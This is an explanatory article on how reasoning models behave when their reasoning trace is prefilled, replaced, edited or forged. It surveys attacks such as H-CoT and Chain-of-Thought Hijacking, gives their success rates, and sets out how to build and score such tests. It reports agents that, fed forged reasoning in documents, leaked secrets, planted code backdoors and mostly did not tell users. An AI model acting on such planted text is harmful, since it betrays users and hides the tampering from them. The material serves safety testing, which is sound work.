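# Safety of reasoning models when their reasoning trace is prefilled or edited

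## How a reasoning model comes to continue text it did not write

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer to the user. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Developers train models to reason mainly because it improves their results in mathematics and programming, but many also rely on the trace for safety, on the theory that a model is more likely to refuse a dangerous request if it has space to consider the request first. Because the trace is text, people can write some of it themselves in many settings. Tampered reasoning is any trace that someone other than the model has written or changed, and it matters because the final answer depends on what the trace contains.

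### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until a token comes up that marks the end of the output. If $x$ stands for the request and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the output tokens, the model's distribution for each token is

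$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ means all the output tokens before position $t$. Engineers call such models autoregressive, since each output becomes part of the next input.

The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, and it has no other memory of what went before. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, describe the continuity of a conversation as an illusion: the application sends all the earlier messages again with each new one. Anthropic's interface for developers makes this plain. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless, and the earlier turns that appear under Claude's name need not have come from Claude. Developers can make them up. (A beta feature now stores a conversation on Anthropic's servers for a few minutes, which saves resending it. The model still works from the text.)

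A token is the same input to a model whether the model generated it or somebody typed it into the model's earlier output. Nothing attached to the token records who wrote it. The model might still infer from style or content that a passage is unlike its own, and Brůna and colleagues cite work that found some ability of this kind in recent Claude models.

### Templates, turns and the reasoning block

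All chat models "continue a sequence of tokens", according to *Chat templates*, a Hugging Face guide to a popular open-source library. They become chat models through further training on conversations in a fixed format. A chat template converts a list of messages into that format, using control tokens to mark where each message starts and ends and whether it comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, or the assistant (the model). The formats are arbitrary, and Hugging Face shows two chat models, built from the same Mistral base model, that mark turns quite differently. It warns that either would perform far worse with the wrong markers.

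The template usually adds a marker after the user's message to open the assistant turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message.

Reasoning models are also trained to begin their turn with a block of reasoning, enclosed by special opening and closing tokens, and only then write the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are open-weight (anyone can download the parameters and run them), use named channels for the same purpose. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists "analysis" for the reasoning, "commentary" for calls to outside tools and "final" for what the user reads. OpenAI also tells developers to remove the reasoning traces of past turns as a conversation goes on. The application has to do this, and the model cannot enforce it.

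A reasoning model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its answer, one token at a time. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) defines two stages, in which the reasoning tokens depend on the input and the reasoning so far, and the answer depends on the input and the whole trace.

### Prefill

A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's own turn, which the model continues. Most uses are harmless. For example, a developer who wants a reply in the JSON data format can begin it with a bracket and a field name. Anthropic's guide gives an example in which the prompt is a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant", the prefill is "The answer is (", and the output is limited to one more token. Claude fills in the letter C. The software leaves off the marker that would end the assistant's message, so the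 model continues that message instead of starting a new one.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, give the formula. If someone fixes the first $k$ tokens of the reply as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, then the model draws the next one as

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

This is the ordinary next-token distribution, with the inserted tokens standing where the model's own would have stood.

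In a reasoning model, it also matters whether the prefill goes in the answer or the reasoning trace. In Hugging Face's library, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot continue reasoning inside it. Prefilling the trace leaves the block open, so the model extends the reasoning and then answers. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Smith and colleagues, 2026) divides this output into the inserted beginning, the model's continuation of the trace, and the final answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls every token and can prefill either place. With a hosted model, the options depend on the provider. Brůna and colleagues note that OpenAI's interfaces ignore an assistant turn supplied for continuation, while DeepSeek's accepts text in the reasoning field as well as the answer.

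### Refusal training, and what three words can do to it

A base model, which has only been pretrained on a large body of text, will often continue a harmful request with harmful help. Developers then train it to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it requests paired with good responses and raise the probability of those responses. In reinforcement learning, they let it write its own responses and reward the better ones, usually with a second model as judge. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to recall and apply written safety policies in its reasoning trace. OpenAI has since moved away from a strict choice between refusing and complying. For GPT-5, it used the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy.

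Whatever the method, the training changes probabilities, and a harmless example shows how far an inserted opening can undo the change. Suppose a book club runs an assistant trained not to give away endings, and a member asks who the culprit is in a detective novel. All the figures here are invented. The first token of the reply is "Sorry" with probability 0.96, "The" with probability 0.03 and "Well" with probability 0.01. Replies that begin with "Sorry" go on to decline 99% of the time, those that begin with "The" 30% of the time ("The fun is in finding out"), and those that begin with "Well" half the time. The overall chance of declining is

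$$0.96 \times 0.99 + 0.03 \times 0.30 + 0.01 \times 0.50 \approx 0.964$$

or odds of about 27 to 1 in favour. Now somebody begins the reply for the model.

| Text already in the reply | Chance that the reply declines |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.964 |
| "The" | 0.30 |
| "The culprit" | 0.10 |
| "The culprit is" | 0.02 |

Prefilling the three words "The culprit is" changes the odds from 27 to 1 in favour of declining to 49 to 1 against, with no change to the model. The model would rarely open a reply with these words on its own. If it starts with "The" with probability 0.03, follows that with "culprit" with probability 0.4, and then writes "is" with probability 0.9, the probability of this opening is 0.03 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about once in ninety replies. With the prefill, every reply opens this way.

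Where the inserted text stops also matters. Little except a name can follow "The culprit is", but a finished sentence such as "I know how this one ends." leaves the next token fairly open, and "But I won't spoil it" is a natural continuation. Brůna and colleagues suggest that this is why a complete passage of inserted reasoning had almost no effect on the three models they attacked until they added an unfinished opening to the answer. The explanation is plausible, but they have not yet tested it directly.

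### Refusals a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each in a base and a safety-trained version. On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained models began their replies with one or two stock refusal phrases more than 96% of the time. When the researchers put a refusal phrase of a few words at the start of the base models' replies, harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% of cases for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal without safety training once the opening words were supplied.

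That gives training an easy shortcut, and Qi and colleagues found signs that it had taken it. They fed harmful answers to the safety-trained and base models and compared, at each position, the two models' probabilities for the next token. The gap was large over the first few tokens and small afterwards. Split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into its first token and the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

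Training can drive the product to zero by lowering only the first factor, leaving the second at 1. If more training cut the chance of the book club's assistant opening with "The" from 0.03 to 0.001, spoilers would become rarer in ordinary use, but the 0.02 in the last row of the table would not change. Consistent with this, when Qi and colleagues prefilled a growing number of tokens from a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over half.

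Part of the cause is the training data. People who write example refusals do not write ones that begin with half a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with "I cannot" never produces such a beginning for reinforcement learning to penalise. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give another reason, which would hold even if the training target were a full-length refusal. The training loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.9, and training changes the model strongly. Once the refusal is under way, the base model may give each further word a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 0.02, and training hardly changes it. They prove a version of this in which, wherever the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$,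 the gradient of its next-token probabilities is smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. They acknowledge that this premise is an idealisation. In two Llama base models, the probabilities they measured rose steeply after the first few tokens but settled nearer 0.5 than 1. Their account also predicts that models remain vulnerable after the opening, and they found that a short harmful passage inserted well into a refusal could still make the reply harmful.

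It is less clear how well this describes the models of late 2026. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as a known property of current models, but it cites Qi and colleagues, whose models are now several generations old. Training can also make alignment deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages on preferred and rejected answers suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard version of the same method, and the advantage persisted 100 tokens into the response. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of three recent models that Brůna and colleagues tested, barely yielded to prefill. The 2024 finding is best read as describing what refusal training does by default.

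### What a reasoning stage might change

A model without a reasoning stage has to decide whether to refuse as its reply begins. A reasoning model could decide anywhere in its trace, so there is some hope that it can recover from a tampered start. If it still has twenty sentences of its own to write before the answer, and each has a 5% chance of turning back to safety, the chance of at least one turn is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Some evidence favours longer reasoning in general. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini were harder to attack in many settings when they reasoned for longer, with important exceptions. Wu and colleagues saw the same in open-weight models when the attack was an instruction hidden in a document. For plainly harmful requests, the extra reasoning did very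 little. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens to reason with or 16,000.

Wu and colleagues argue that a longer trace is also more likely to contain something harmful. If each token has at least a probability $p$ of being harmful, a trace of length $L$ contains something harmful with probability at least $1-(1-p)^L$. For $p = 0.001$ and a trace of 2,000 tokens, that is at least 86%. This bound applies to harm in the trace itself, which matters if someone can read it. Someone who can write to the trace can also influence everything the model generates after the insertion, including the answer.

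The evidence casts doubt on the hopeful assumption that each sentence gives a reasoning model a fresh chance to reconsider. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut short the traces of four open-weight reasoning models at various points and sampled several answers from each cut. With a fifth of the trace fixed, nearly all the answers agreed on whether to refuse. A simple classifier could predict the outcome fairly well from the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found a larger role for the trace. They sampled five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each trace, and for a good share of prompts the outcome depended on which trace the model wrote. One small model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs), consistently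 refused after one opening sentence and consistently complied after another with almost the same meaning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had explicit safety training, settled on an outcome more gradually.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the turning point only in prompts where the traces had disagreed. In both cases, the early part of the trace strongly influences the outcome. But both groups studied reasoning that the models had written themselves, and an outsider can insert an opening that the model would hardly ever produce.

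Training seldom prepares a model to continue reasoning it did not write. Peng and colleagues note that reinforcement learning commonly rewards a good final answer reached from the model's own reasoning, but in use that reasoning may start out flawed. They found that models given the first 200 words of a less safe model's trace tended to produce less safe answers. Meanwhile, developers increasingly do safety training through the reasoning trace, as in deliberative alignment. Does this training keep the final answer safe when someone has tampered with the reasoning?

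## Choosing which kinds of tampering to test

Which kinds of tampering to test depends on who is tampering and what they can write. Someone who has downloaded a model can replace its whole reasoning trace, while a stranger who comments on a web page can affect a model only if an AI agent reads the comment. A model may withstand one of these attackers but not the other, so a tester should first pick an attacker and then work out what that attacker could do.

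### Four levels of access

A person who runs an open-weight model has the most control. They can read the whole trace, stop the model at any point, edit what it has written and let it continue. They can also remove any filter that the developer recommends.

Customers of a hosted service can do less, but some services let them prefill the answer, and a few also let them prefill the reasoning. Brůna and colleagues point out that this attacker needs only an account and some knowledge of the message format, which ordinary customers already have. Leaving out the reasoning field does not fully prevent this kind of tampering. Google's service for Gemini 3 Flash Preview had no such field, so they wrote an imitation reasoning block at the start of the answer. Prefilling the answer with only a stock opening got harmful help for 78% of requests, and adding the imitation block before it raised this to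 99%.

Most people can only send messages, through a chatbot's app or a service that ignores prefills. They can't put text in the model's turn, but they can send text that looks like reasoning, read the reply and try again.

An attacker who plants text never talks to the model directly. They leave the text in a web page, email or file that an agent is likely to open. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line on a user's behalf. The user means no harm and usually makes a harmless request. The damage comes from an action the agent takes, such as uploading a file of passwords. The attacker may still know the model well. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows which open-weight model the agent uses and can run a copy to prepare the text.

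### Six kinds of tampering

Suppose the request is "Explain how to [TASK]", where [TASK] is something harmful. The table shows where the attacker's text goes in each kind of tampering, with that text represented by capitals in brackets.

| Kind | Request | Reasoning trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | Explain how to [TASK] | model's own | model's own |
| Unsafe opening | same | [UNSAFE OPENING], then model's own | model's own |
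| Replaced trace | same | [COMPLETE TRACE] | model's own |
| Edit inside the trace | same | model's own, with a [CHANGED STEP] | model's own |
| Emptied or skipped trace | same | nothing | often an [ANSWER OPENING], then model's own |
| Repeated resets | same | [UNSAFE OPENING], model's own, [CALL TO RESTART], [UNSAFE OPENING], model's own | model's own |
| Forged reasoning | same, plus [FORGED REASONING] | model's own | model's own |

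A model given an unsafe opening can still recover, because it writes the rest of the trace itself. The length of the opening is worth varying. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which proposes a training method, does this to test whether models recover as well from deep in a bad line of reasoning as from near its start. Testers should also try openings that argue for refusing a harmless request, because a model that passes the tests on harmful requests by refusing everything will fail these. Peng and colleagues call both kinds of opening counter-aligned prefills.

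If the attacker supplies the complete trace, the model can recover only in the answer. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) adds that an attacker can write a plan for the answer into the trace, including how detailed it should be, and so get more tailored harmful help than by removing the reasoning.

Repeated resets test whether a model's recovery lasts. Peng and colleagues insert an unsafe opening and let the model continue, then add a sentence telling it to disregard what came before, insert the opening again and let it write a new ending, for up to three rounds. For one of their comparison models, with 8 billion parameters and ordinary reinforcement learning for safety, the result depended on the kind of tampering. Its safety score, the share of its final answers to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe, was 96.8% with no tampering, 79.2% after an unsafe opening, 70.3% with the whole trace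 replaced and 69.7% after three rounds of resets. The first opening accounted for about two-thirds of the drop seen after three rounds.

That ordering does not hold for every model. Struppek and colleagues got harmful help from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for only 25% of requests when they prefilled its trace, even though they counted a request as successful if any of more than a hundred attempts worked. When they left the trace empty and prefilled the answer instead, the figure was at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning lowered the model's score on one mathematics benchmark by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill, but Struppek and colleagues suggest that this matters little for harmful requests that need only factual knowledge.

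They also wrote an opening specifically for gpt-oss-120b that imitated the model's usual safety analysis but concluded that the request was safe. It succeeded on 92% of requests and lowered mathematics scores by less than 5 points. Tests with generic openings had badly understated the risk. Testers also need to check that emptying the trace actually stops the model from reasoning, because two recent groups of Qwen3 models largely ignored the marker that should have closed the trace and reasoned anyway.

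An attacker who edits a trace changes what the model has already written, perhaps by deleting the sentence in which it recognised the danger or rewording a conclusion. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether four open-weight models notice such changes. They inserted an irrelevant step, deleted the second half of the trace, paraphrased it or swapped in another model's trace, and left half the traces unchanged as a control. Even when warned that the trace might have been altered, the models generally did only modestly better than guessing. In early trials without the warning, they performed at chance.

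When Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had been reworded or removed, the models located it only a few per cent of the time. They found an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. These results suggest that testers should not count on a model to spot an edit. All the questions were on mathematics, science and general knowledge, so the study does not show how the models would answer a harmful request after an edit.

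Forged reasoning is a borderline case, since the model still writes its own trace afterwards. It belongs here because models seem to treat text that resembles their reasoning as their own, wherever it appears. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026) added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models. o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models gave harmful help on more than 80% of the requests, and the three GPT-5 models did so on between 17% and 52%. Without the forged reasoning, the rate was at most 4%.

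The next table sets the kinds of tampering against the levels of access.

| Kind | Runs the model | Service that accepts a prefill | Messages only | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe opening | yes | if it accepts reasoning text | no | no |
| Replaced trace | yes | if it accepts reasoning text | no | no |
| Edit inside the trace | yes | if it accepts reasoning text | no | no |
| Emptied or skipped trace | yes | sometimes, by prefilling the answer | no | no |
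| Repeated resets | yes | if it accepts reasoning text | no | no |
| Forged reasoning | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### H-CoT

Forged reasoning is the only kind of tampering that anyone can do. Its best-known early demonstration is *H-CoT*, short for "hijacking chain-of-thought", an attack that Kuo, Zhang and colleagues published in February 2025. They wrote 50 extremely harmful requests and presented each as teaching material, for instance for police officers. They then studied the reasoning that models displayed to users and divided it into a phase where the model considers whether policy allows the request and a phase where it works out the answer.

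They first forged the policy check, rewriting it to conclude that the request was acceptable and pasting it into the message, but OpenAI's o1 still refused. Forging only the problem-solving phase, based on reasoning that o1 had displayed for milder questions, worked far better. They think the forged passage leads the model past the policy check and straight into the task, and they support this with an argument from information theory, which they describe as an analogy and not a formal proof.

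| Model | Attack success rate without H-CoT | With H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| OpenAI o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% |

H-CoT had the largest effect on OpenAI's models, which had refused almost everything without it. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking already gave harmful help most of the time, so their high figures are weak evidence of the attack's effect. Forged reasoning based on o1 also worked on the version of o3-mini that Kuo and colleagues tested, which did not display its reasoning. An attacker may therefore need to see only a related model's trace. The OpenAI figures date from January 2025, and by February o1 had become noticeably less safe on the same requests.

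Later success rates for H-CoT are lower. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, reran it on four newer models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded on 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% for o4-mini, 66% for Grok 3 Mini and 11% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Better safety training may explain part of the drop, but the requests and the judge also changed. Zhao and colleagues were also running H-CoT as a baseline for their own attack, and baselines are rarely tuned as well as they could be.

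Forged policy checks can work on models other than o1. Kuo and colleagues left the policy check in when they attacked DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, and it did not trigger refusals. Ye and colleagues forged passages that argued openly that the request was allowed, and these worked on o4-mini, a later OpenAI model. A test should include forged reasoning both with and without a policy check.

### Chain-of-Thought Hijacking

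Zhao and colleagues' own attack, first posted in October 2025, uses a long, harmless puzzle, such as a logic grid or a Sudoku, instead of forged reasoning. The attacker wraps the harmful request in the puzzle, and the model often reasons about the puzzle for more than five minutes before it gets to the request. A second model writes the prompts, then revises them according to whether the target refused and how long it reasoned.

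On the same 100 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet. On a sample of 50 requests, it succeeded 68% to 76% of the time against GPT-5-mini, with the lowest rate at high reasoning effort. All of these models date from 2025. The comparison with H-CoT is also a little unfair, since H-CoT needs only one message and this attack goes through rounds of revision.

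A small pilot study on the open-weight model s1-32B had suggested the idea. The model complied with 51% of 100 harmful requests when it reasoned as usual, 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning, and 27% when the researchers cut the trace down to a short placeholder. Emptying the trace is therefore not dangerous in itself, at least for this model. The tests on gpt-oss combined an emptied trace with a prefilled answer.

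Zhao and colleagues call their explanation refusal dilution. In the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. As the puzzle reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the pattern weakened on harmful requests and the model attended relatively less to the harmful part of the prompt. This is good evidence for refusal dilution in Qwen3-14B, but outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of the commercial models, so whether the same thing happens in them is a guess.

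Chain-of-Thought Hijacking is not tampering in the strict sense. The model writes the whole trace itself, and the prompt does not pose as reasoning, so refusing prefills and stripping out forged reasoning would not stop the attack. Training a model to recover from an unsafe start may not help much either, because the trace starts with a harmless puzzle. It is better to run this attack alongside the tampering tests but report its results separately, since a single figure for "reasoning attacks" would not show which problem a defence has solved.

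### Which kinds to test

Before an open-weight release, developers should test all six kinds. They should start with the emptied trace with a prefilled answer, because of its effect on gpt-oss, and with unsafe openings of several lengths. At least some openings should imitate the model's own way of checking a request, since a determined attacker will write one that does. If time is short, edits inside the trace can come last. Anyone who can edit a trace can also replace all of it, so editing gives an attacker little extra power, except perhaps by making the tampering harder for a monitor to detect. Repeated resets matter most when the developer says that the model recovers, because a single opening cannot show whether the recovery lasts.

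Testers of a hosted service should first check what each endpoint accepts, because a company may refuse prefills at one and accept them at another. Where the service accepts reasoning text, they should insert an unsafe trace both with and without an unfinished opening to the answer. A tester who inserted only reasoning would have concluded that all three models Brůna and colleagues attacked were safe, but with an answer opening added, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave harmful help for up to 76% of requests. Where the service accepts only an answer prefill, testers should try putting an imitation reasoning block in it. A service that accepts neither still needs tests of forged reasoning in ordinary messages, and Chain-of-Thought Hijacking is also most relevant there.

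Tests of an agent should put forged reasoning in everything it reads from outside, including web pages, documents and tool output, because testing with plain instructions alone can make a vulnerable agent look safe. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. The instruction alone worked at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56% to 70% of the time. Illendula and colleagues planted text in a business document to try to make agents leak secrets or put a backdoor into a code repository. Plain instructions never worked in 50 attempts per condition. Forged reasoning in the style of the target model made MiniMax-M2.5 leak secrets in 42% of attempts and plant the backdoor in 50%. For GLM-5.2, the rates were 16% and zero.

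Forged reasoning in the other model's style was less effective on MiniMax-M2.5, at 20% and 14%, so testers should use the target's own style where they can get it. They should also run each passage with and without the markers that normally enclose reasoning. Removing the markers cut the success rate on MiniMax-M2.5 to 8% and 10%, but in a separate test, where Illendula and colleagues put short forged thoughts in user messages, removing them made no clear difference to one of the three models.

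The tester should record what the agent did and whether it told the user about the planted text. When the planted text was forged reasoning in MiniMax-M2.5's own style, with markers, the model's final answer didn't mention it in about 70% of runs, compared with 2% when the text was plain instructions. Some agents save their reasoning and read it back later. If anyone else can write to that storage, the agent also needs the tests for a replaced or edited trace.

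## Building and scoring a test

After settling on an attacker and the kinds of tampering, the tester has to choose requests and a baseline, produce the text to insert, and set the scoring rules. The rules need the most care because research groups score the same behaviour differently, and the choice of rules can make a model look safe or unsafe.

### Choosing the requests

Tampering studies often use three sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT, introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), has 313 requests covering disinformation, hate, illegal goods, non-violent crime, sexual content and violence. Its questions are detailed enough that a judge can check the answers against the facts. ClearHarm has 179 requests, focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Struppek and colleagues made it their main set because every request in it is unambiguously harmful.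 AdvBench is older and contains duplicates and near-duplicates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used a subset of 50 requests that earlier researchers had chosen to remove them. Near-duplicates add little to a test, since a model that fails on one wording will probably fail on the other.

The number of requests in a test limits what it can show. If a model fails on half the requests, the margin of error from sampling is about 5.5 percentage points with 313 requests, 7 with 179 and 14 with 50. Fifty requests are enough to show that a model nearly always fails, but too few to show reliably that a defence has cut the failure rate by ten percentage points.

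Some requests in these collections are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests that another group had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of them were scored as successful attacks when no attack was used, and in some categories the figure reached 94%. One request asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Of ten requests about political activities, the researchers considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. In a tampering test, a harmless request counts as a success for the attacker regardless of the inserted text. Testers should first read the untouched model's answers and drop any request whose answer nobody would object to.

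A test also needs harmless requests, to catch a model that refuses everything. The most useful ones sound harmful, like a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Peng and colleagues used XSTest and the harmless part of FORTRESS, a set about national security and public safety. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) added about 1,000 requests from a third set, OR-Bench.

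If the developer has trained the model to recover from tampering, the test requests must not overlap with the training requests. Zhou and colleagues checked this for their own models, but an outside tester usually can't. Because all of these sets are public and may have been used in training, it is worth writing a few dozen private requests and checking whether the results hold on them.

### Producing the text to insert

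The simplest way to get an unsafe opening is to take it from another model's trace. Peng and colleagues gave each StrongREJECT request to a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, and used the first 200 words of its trace as the opening. The tested model then continued from there. These openings are fluent, specific to the request and take little compute to produce, but they aren't always unsafe. The small model gave a safe final answer to about 14% of the requests, and the first 200 words of a trace may not yet favor either complying or refusing. The tester should read a sample of the openings and record how many argue for compliance.

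Zhou and colleagues made the small model's contribution more predictable by starting it with a fixed sentence that commits to giving a detailed plan, then taking the next 100 tokens the model wrote. The drawback is that every insertion begins with the same words, which a model could learn to recognise.

Attacks are stronger when the prefilled text is better written. Brůna and colleagues had an uncensored model write a complete line of harmful reasoning for each request, ending with a sentence meant to discourage the tested model from reasoning further. Struppek and colleagues defined 23 strategies, such as imitating a system message or citing an invented paper, and made five variants of each for every request. A version of Google's Gemma 3 27B with its refusals removed wrote the text for twenty of the strategies, and a short program scrambled existing text for the other three. Averaged over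 six models, openings that only agreed to help worked on about 20% of requests, while openings that also named the task worked on 47%. A test that uses one stock phrase for every request will therefore understate the risk.

Writing an opening that imitates the tested model's own safety analysis requires some study of the model first. For gpt-oss-120b, Struppek and colleagues learned the usual form of that analysis from responses to borderline requests outside their test set, to avoid tuning the attack to the requests they would score. They then adapted the opening to each request. They did little polishing, so this approach could probably exceed their 92% success rate.

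A test of recovery training should use inserted text from a different source than the training text. Peng and colleagues trained on openings from a 7-billion-parameter model and tested on openings from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues used the same procedure for training and testing, including a fixed first sentence. Their trained models may have partly learned to recognize that sentence, and their test cannot rule this out.

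### Adding controls

The basic control is the same request with nothing inserted. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has testers measure each model with and without the attack and interpret the attack success rate alongside the rate of unsafe responses to the plain requests. Without this control, an attack can appear to work on a model that was already unsafe.

The next control is a safe opening, which tests whether the harm comes from the content of the inserted text or from the mere presence of text that the model did not write. Peng and colleagues took their control openings from the safest of their DeepSeek-distilled models. Qwen3-4B had a safety score of 95% by itself, 77% after openings from the least safe model and 84% after openings from the safest, so more than half of the drop also appeared in the control. Perhaps any text it did not write makes Qwen3-4B less safe. But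 the "safest" model had a safety score of only 72%, so many of its openings may have been poor examples of safe reasoning. Telling these explanations apart requires control openings that a person has checked are safe.

Borrowing reasoning from a weak model can also lower scores simply because that reasoning is bad. On mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.6% when Peng and colleagues started its reasoning with the small model's openings, even though those openings contained nothing unsafe.

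Testing on harmless requests requires overcautious openings, which argue for refusing. To produce these for training, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on safety data alone until it tended to refuse, then collected its traces on harmless requests. A tester can do the same, or use an ordinary model that leans towards caution. Openings from Qwen3-4B cut the share of XSTest requests that a 32-billion-parameter model answered helpfully from 97% to 88%, while openings from the larger model raised Qwen3-4B's share from 84% to 93%. Peng and colleagues' main comparison of training methods inserted openings only for harmful requests.

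A test that combines several kinds of tampering also needs to try each kind alone. Brůna and colleagues ran the same 100 requests through all six combinations of two trace conditions (untouched or replaced) and three answer conditions (no opening, a stock opening or one that names the task). For DeepSeek V4 Flash, inserted reasoning had no effect alone but raised the success rate of the stock opening from 19% to 65%. Testing only the combined attack could not have separated the effect of the reasoning from that of the opening.

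A final control estimates how high the score can go. Struppek and colleagues ran versions of the models with refusals removed, without any prefill. They got harmful help for 98% of requests from gpt-oss-120b but only 78% from Qwen3-Next Thinking, with five runs each. An attack that scores 75% on Qwen3-Next Thinking therefore does nearly as well as removing the model's refusals, even though the score might suggest partial resistance.

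### Giving the baseline the same number of tries

"Attack success rate" can mean at least three things, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives each its own formula. One is the average over all tries. Another counts a request as broken if any of $N$ tries succeeds, and another counts it if any of several versions of the attack succeeds. Struppek and colleagues report two rates of the any-success type. Let $S(r,a,v)$ be 1 if variant $v$ of strategy $a$ gets harmful help for request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ the set of requests, the any-strategy rate is

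$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v)$$

and the best-strategy rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{v} S(r,a,v).$$

Suppose three strategies break six, five and four of ten requests, and nine of the ten fall to at least one strategy. The best-strategy rate is 60%, which describes an attacker who knows which strategy to use. The any-strategy rate is 90%, which describes an attacker who tries each strategy until one works. The best-strategy rate is slightly too high because the tester picks the best strategy from the same results used to score it. Picking the strategy on one set of requests and scoring it on another removes this bias.

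Repeated tries raise the rate even when the attack adds nothing. If each independent try has probability $p$ of failing, the chance of at least one failure in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Struppek and colleagues use 23 strategies with 5 variants each, which makes 115 tries per request. If a model gives harmful help 2% of the time when someone simply asks, 115 plain tries will produce harmful help at least once for $1-0.98^{115}$, or about 90%, of requests. An attack with an any-strategy rate of 95% therefore seems to raise failures from 2% to 95% when compared with a single plain try, but raises them only from 90% to 95% when compared with 115 plain tries.

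Struppek and colleagues therefore sent each plain request 115 times. For comparison with the best-strategy rate, they split the plain responses into 23 groups of five and reported the best group. In this example, five tries break a request about 10% of the time, but the best of 23 groups would reach about 14% on 179 requests by chance, so the comparison has to account for that increase.

The 90% figure assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of breaking on each try, but real requests differ, as Chouldechova and colleagues stress. If half the requests had a 4% chance and the other half none, the average would still be 2%, but 115 tries would break only about 50% of them. If the model always failed on two requests in a hundred and never on the rest, 115 tries would break 2%. All three cases have the same single-try average, so the tester has to run the repeated baseline rather than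 calculate it from the formula.

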